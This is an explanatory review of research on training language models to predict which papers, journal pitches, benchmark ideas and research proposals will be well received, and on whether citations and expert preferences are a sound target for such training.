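No program can check whether a research question was worth asking, so some researchers have trained models on how people responded to earlier research: which papers they cited, which articles leading journals published, and which proposals experts preferred. Imitation training gives a model this information only indirectly, mostly through what later authors wrote about a paper.

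### Predicting which paper gets more citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) began with 720,341 pairs of papers. Each pair matched a highly cited paper with a less cited one from the same subfield and about the same date. The matching matters because older papers and papers in large fields get more citations regardless of merit.

The researchers then trained a judge model to predict which of two papers had more citations. The judge read both titles and abstracts and wrote out its reasoning before choosing. It received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the tests, the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and counted a pair as correct only if it chose the right paper both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives the results for their larger Qwen3 judge.

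| What the judge had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention online | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The 2025 papers came out after the papers in the training pairs. The judges still improved by 8.3 to 11.8 points in separate tests on pairs linked to the same faculty member and pairs on closely matched topics, so they had learned more than which authors and topics are popular.

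But an abstract usually gives the results, which nobody knows when choosing a project. In an earlier test, researchers ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how fast they gathered citations in their first 15 months. They removed the results and asked models to compare the remaining ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting the ranking. When Gemini read the full introductions and methods sections, which often discuss results, its ranking correlated with the real one at 0.525. The sample was small and these models had no special training on citations, but knowing the results seems to make the prediction much easier.

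### Predicting journals and benchmark scores

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) removed the results from recent articles, leaving short pitches with only the research question and its theoretical framing. Models had to predict from each pitch which of four prestige tiers experts had assigned to the article's journal. The first version, from March 2026, was called "Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces". The revised version covers eight social sciences, and its new title limits the claim to them.

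The researchers fine-tuned small models (trained them further) on 2,094 to 5,593 earlier articles in each field. The best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for guessing. In management, they could also compare the models with people.

| Who predicted the tier in management | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |
| 48 editors and editorial board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
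| 174 junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| The same editors and board members, individual average | 36.2% |
| 11 leading models from March 2026, average | 31.1% |

The gap is much smaller when the task is to choose between two pitches. GPT-5.2 picked the one from the higher tier in 78.7% of pairs, and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 did so in 84.3%, up from 76.0% before fine-tuning. Models without this training can therefore rank pitches fairly well, but they misjudge where one tier ends and the next begins. Six of the 11 leading models never put a pitch in the lowest tier. The editors likewise agreed moderately on which pitches were better but hardly at all on the exact tier. Much of the fine-tuned models' lead over the editors may therefore come from learning the journals' standards rather than learning what is worth studying.

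*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) compares ideas by their benchmark scores, which depend less on opinion. Its dataset contains 11,488 pairs of ideas that researchers had tested on the same benchmark, with each idea described without its results. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters picked the higher-scoring idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A version that had to reason before answering reached 71.35%.

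Mule and colleagues give two figures for the small model before fine-tuning, 20% and 30%. Both are worse than a coin toss, so part of the improvement probably came from learning how to answer rather than learning about research. But the fine-tuned model kept its advantage when they reworded the ideas, and also on a separate set of comparisons other researchers had built.

A forecaster like this could help an agent avoid many failed experiments. But it learns to rate ideas by their scores on existing benchmarks, which the typical paper also aims to raise, and a new direction may score badly at first. On French translation, for example, the smaller Transformer scored lower than every earlier system it was compared with. A model trained on those results would have learned to rate the older designs higher.

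### From judging ideas to proposing them

Tong and colleagues next used their smaller judge to train a model that proposes research. They gave this model 4,000 highly cited papers from 2025 and asked for a new idea based on each. The model wrote several ideas per paper, the judge compared them, and training made the model more likely to write ideas like the winners.

The larger trained proposer beat its untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons, and in 83.0% when the starting papers came from later in the year. The corresponding figures for the smaller one were 76.5% and 76.0%. The judges were three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro), not people, and they voted on which idea had more potential impact.

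The larger proposer also competed against those three models, which again served as judges. It won 61.0% of comparisons with GPT-5.2, 58.5% with GLM-5 and 43.0% with Gemini 3 Pro, an average of 54.2%. These win rates are weak evidence that researchers would prefer its ideas, because Bao and colleagues found that language models are poor substitutes for scientists as raters.

In a control experiment where the judge had no citation training, the larger proposer still beat its untrained version 73.0% of the time, and 70.5% on the later papers. A proposer that had not improved would win 50%. Roughly two-thirds of the gain therefore came from training the proposer on another language model's judgments, and only about a third depended on citations.

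In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) compared imitation and reward more directly. They extracted the goal and the main idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers and sorted the papers into five levels by citations per year. They trained one model to predict the level from a goal and an idea. They trained a second model to write the published idea from the goal, then rewarded it for ideas that the first model predicted would be highly cited.

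| Stage of training | Ideas judged impactful |
|---|---|
| Before training | 30.66% |
| After imitating published ideas | 26.61% |
| After rewards for predicted citations | 51.66% |

Training the model to imitate papers made its ideas slightly worse, even though highly cited papers were far more common in the sample than in the literature. Training with rewards then made the ideas much better. This is the clearest evidence that a model can learn something from records of how papers were received that it does not learn from imitating them. However, the evaluation also used citations, weighting each comparison by how well cited the original idea was, so it partly measured what the model had been trained for.

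Kale and colleagues criticise Tong's team for pairing papers that usually had different goals, so the judge could succeed by picking the paper on the more popular topic. Their own citation predictor could also rely on topic popularity, since each paper supplied one goal and one idea. But during the reward stage, the predictor compared ideas for the same goal, so a popular topic gave none of them an advantage.

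### Agreeing with experts about proposals

Experts can judge proposals before anyone has carried them out. To build *TASTE*, a benchmark developed at Anthropic, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score proposals by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some had disagreed because they misread a proposal, but more often they had different expectations about what would work or weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently.

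The final benchmark has 92 comparisons between pairs of proposals, drawn from a set of 50. In each comparison, a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these preferences about 77% of the time, which is the estimate of expert performance. This estimate applies only to comparisons in which someone had a clear preference. Claude Fable 5 scored 60% at its maximum reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. The other models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

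Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 comparisons between proposals that answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models tended to pick the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised five models' accuracy on those 18 comparisons by an average of 17 points.

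The models also gave novelty too little weight. When Baig and colleagues asked the same five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, their answers correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences, but only −0.22 to 0.12 with the models' own preferences. So the models could partly recognise which proposals were new, but did not favour them. The researchers also tended to prefer proposals the models considered harder to complete. Training on these experts' judgments might therefore lead a model towards newer and harder projects.

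In a small blind trial in December 2025, the TASTE team used a model to generate 40 proposals, chose the best two and entered them in a real selection round for Anthropic's research fellowship. Nobody noticed that a model had written them. One ranked last and the other 37th out of 74.

### Choosing the next step in a project

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test for which Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, was about to take a detour that set the work back. Models saw only what had happened up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's idea was better. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

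These figures don't show that the model has better judgment overall, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher went wrong. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If that figure applied to Mythos Preview and the two kinds of moment were equally common, the model would win about 42% of the time overall. The judge was also a Claude model, and nobody tested whether the suggestions worked.

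Anthropic's test measures something different from TASTE. In TASTE, a model chooses between complete proposals, and the right answer is the one experts preferred without knowing the outcome. In Anthropic's test, the model is given a problem, such as finding out why a training run keeps crashing, and has to come up with the step itself, which is then judged with hindsight. So a model could become very good at such decisions and still choose poor problems.

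Trehan and Chopra tested a larger decision, what a project should pursue next, by giving eight models pairs of research directions. Ten people in a pilot study chose the authors' own recommendation in only 61.1% of their answers, so it was not always the obvious choice. In 169 cases, a model preferred the alternative whichever order the two were shown in. In 35 of those, it chose scaling up or generalising the existing work over a new method or an application. These choices could reflect a preference for incremental research, but Trehan and Chopra did not adjust for how often each kind of alternative was available.

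### Whether well-received research is the right target

Citations, publication decisions and benchmark scores all reflect the preferences of the field that produced them. If reviewers and citing authors favour familiar work, a model that predicts their choices more accurately will favour it more reliably. Gong and colleagues accept that their models may inherit biases towards incremental work and dominant theories. Trehan and Chopra avoided citations partly because they also reflect authors' visibility and prestige. The judge that Tong's team trained on citations also predicted reviewers' scores well, which could be because both measures reflect good research or because both reflect the same prejudice.

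Against this, a model trained to find the best-received work can do better than the average paper even if reception is a poor measure of quality. Suppose that a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with how well research is received, and that reception has a correlation of 0.3 with quality and −0.1 with ambition. Suppose also that the scores follow a bell curve and that the judge's errors are unrelated to quality or ambition. Out of 100 proposals, the one with the highest score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average score. Its expected quality and ambition, in standard deviations from the average, are then

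quality: 0.6 × 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.45

ambition: 0.6 × (−0.1) × 2.5 = −0.15

The chosen proposal would be better than about two-thirds of the others but slightly less ambitious than average, so the objection and the reply can both be right. If the judge were more accurate, with scores that correlated 0.9 with reception, both effects would be 50% larger.

It is uncertain whether more ambitious research is really received less well. The scientists Bao and colleagues studied cared more about whether a hypothesis was likely than whether it was new, but conference reviewers' ratings rose most with praise for originality, and the TASTE researchers preferred proposals that seemed novel. The trained proposers' win rates and impact ratings don't answer the question either, because an idea can win by being a more useful small improvement. Researchers could test this by asking people to classify proposals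 a model wrote before and after reward training, without telling them which were which, and counting how many opened a new question.

A single community-wide judgment also hides disagreements that may be useful. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare pairs of proposals, and found that some had opposite preferences about the same pair. Their method could learn these differences from only 15 comparisons per person. Training every model on the average preference would remove some of this variety.

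### What later outcomes would add

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential papers receive few citations at first. If this happens more often to ambitious papers, the date at which researchers count citations could change what a model learns. In an invented field with 900 routine papers and 100 ambitious ones, suppose the following shares become highly cited:

| Time since publication | Routine papers highly cited | Ambitious papers highly cited | Ambitious share of highly cited papers |
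|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 15 years | 10% | 20% | 18% |

Ambitious papers make up 10% of this field. A model rewarded for resembling the highly cited papers would learn to propose ambitious work less often than the field does if the reward were based on the early citation counts, and more often if it were based on the later ones.

Later citations can also show where reviewers went wrong. In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 2,365 papers on AI and machine learning that were rejected and later published. By December 2025, 211 of them (8.9%) had at least 29 citations. They trained a model to predict citations instead of reviewers' scores. Among the 1,000 most cited of these papers, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.492 for the human ratings. The comparison is not quite fair to reviewers, because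 they are not asked to predict citations.

Outcomes can include whether other groups reproduced a result or still use the method, as well as citation counts. Fan and colleagues have a method for turning such evidence into advice. A teacher model receives information about what happened after a proposal and identifies why a student model misjudged it. For example, the student may have scored novelty too high because it relied on claims that the proposal did not support. The teacher then revises the student's scoring guide, but the student still receives only information that was available when the proposal was written.

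Training examples get old while researchers wait for outcomes. When Gong and colleagues trained a model on management articles from 2015 to 2020, its accuracy on recent articles was 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer ones. The model trained on older articles put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, apparently because journals had become more selective. A language model may also have memorized which older papers became famous, which would make its judgment look better than it is.

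An ambitious idea that nobody tried will have no citations even after 15 years, so a model can't learn from citations whether researchers were right not to try it.
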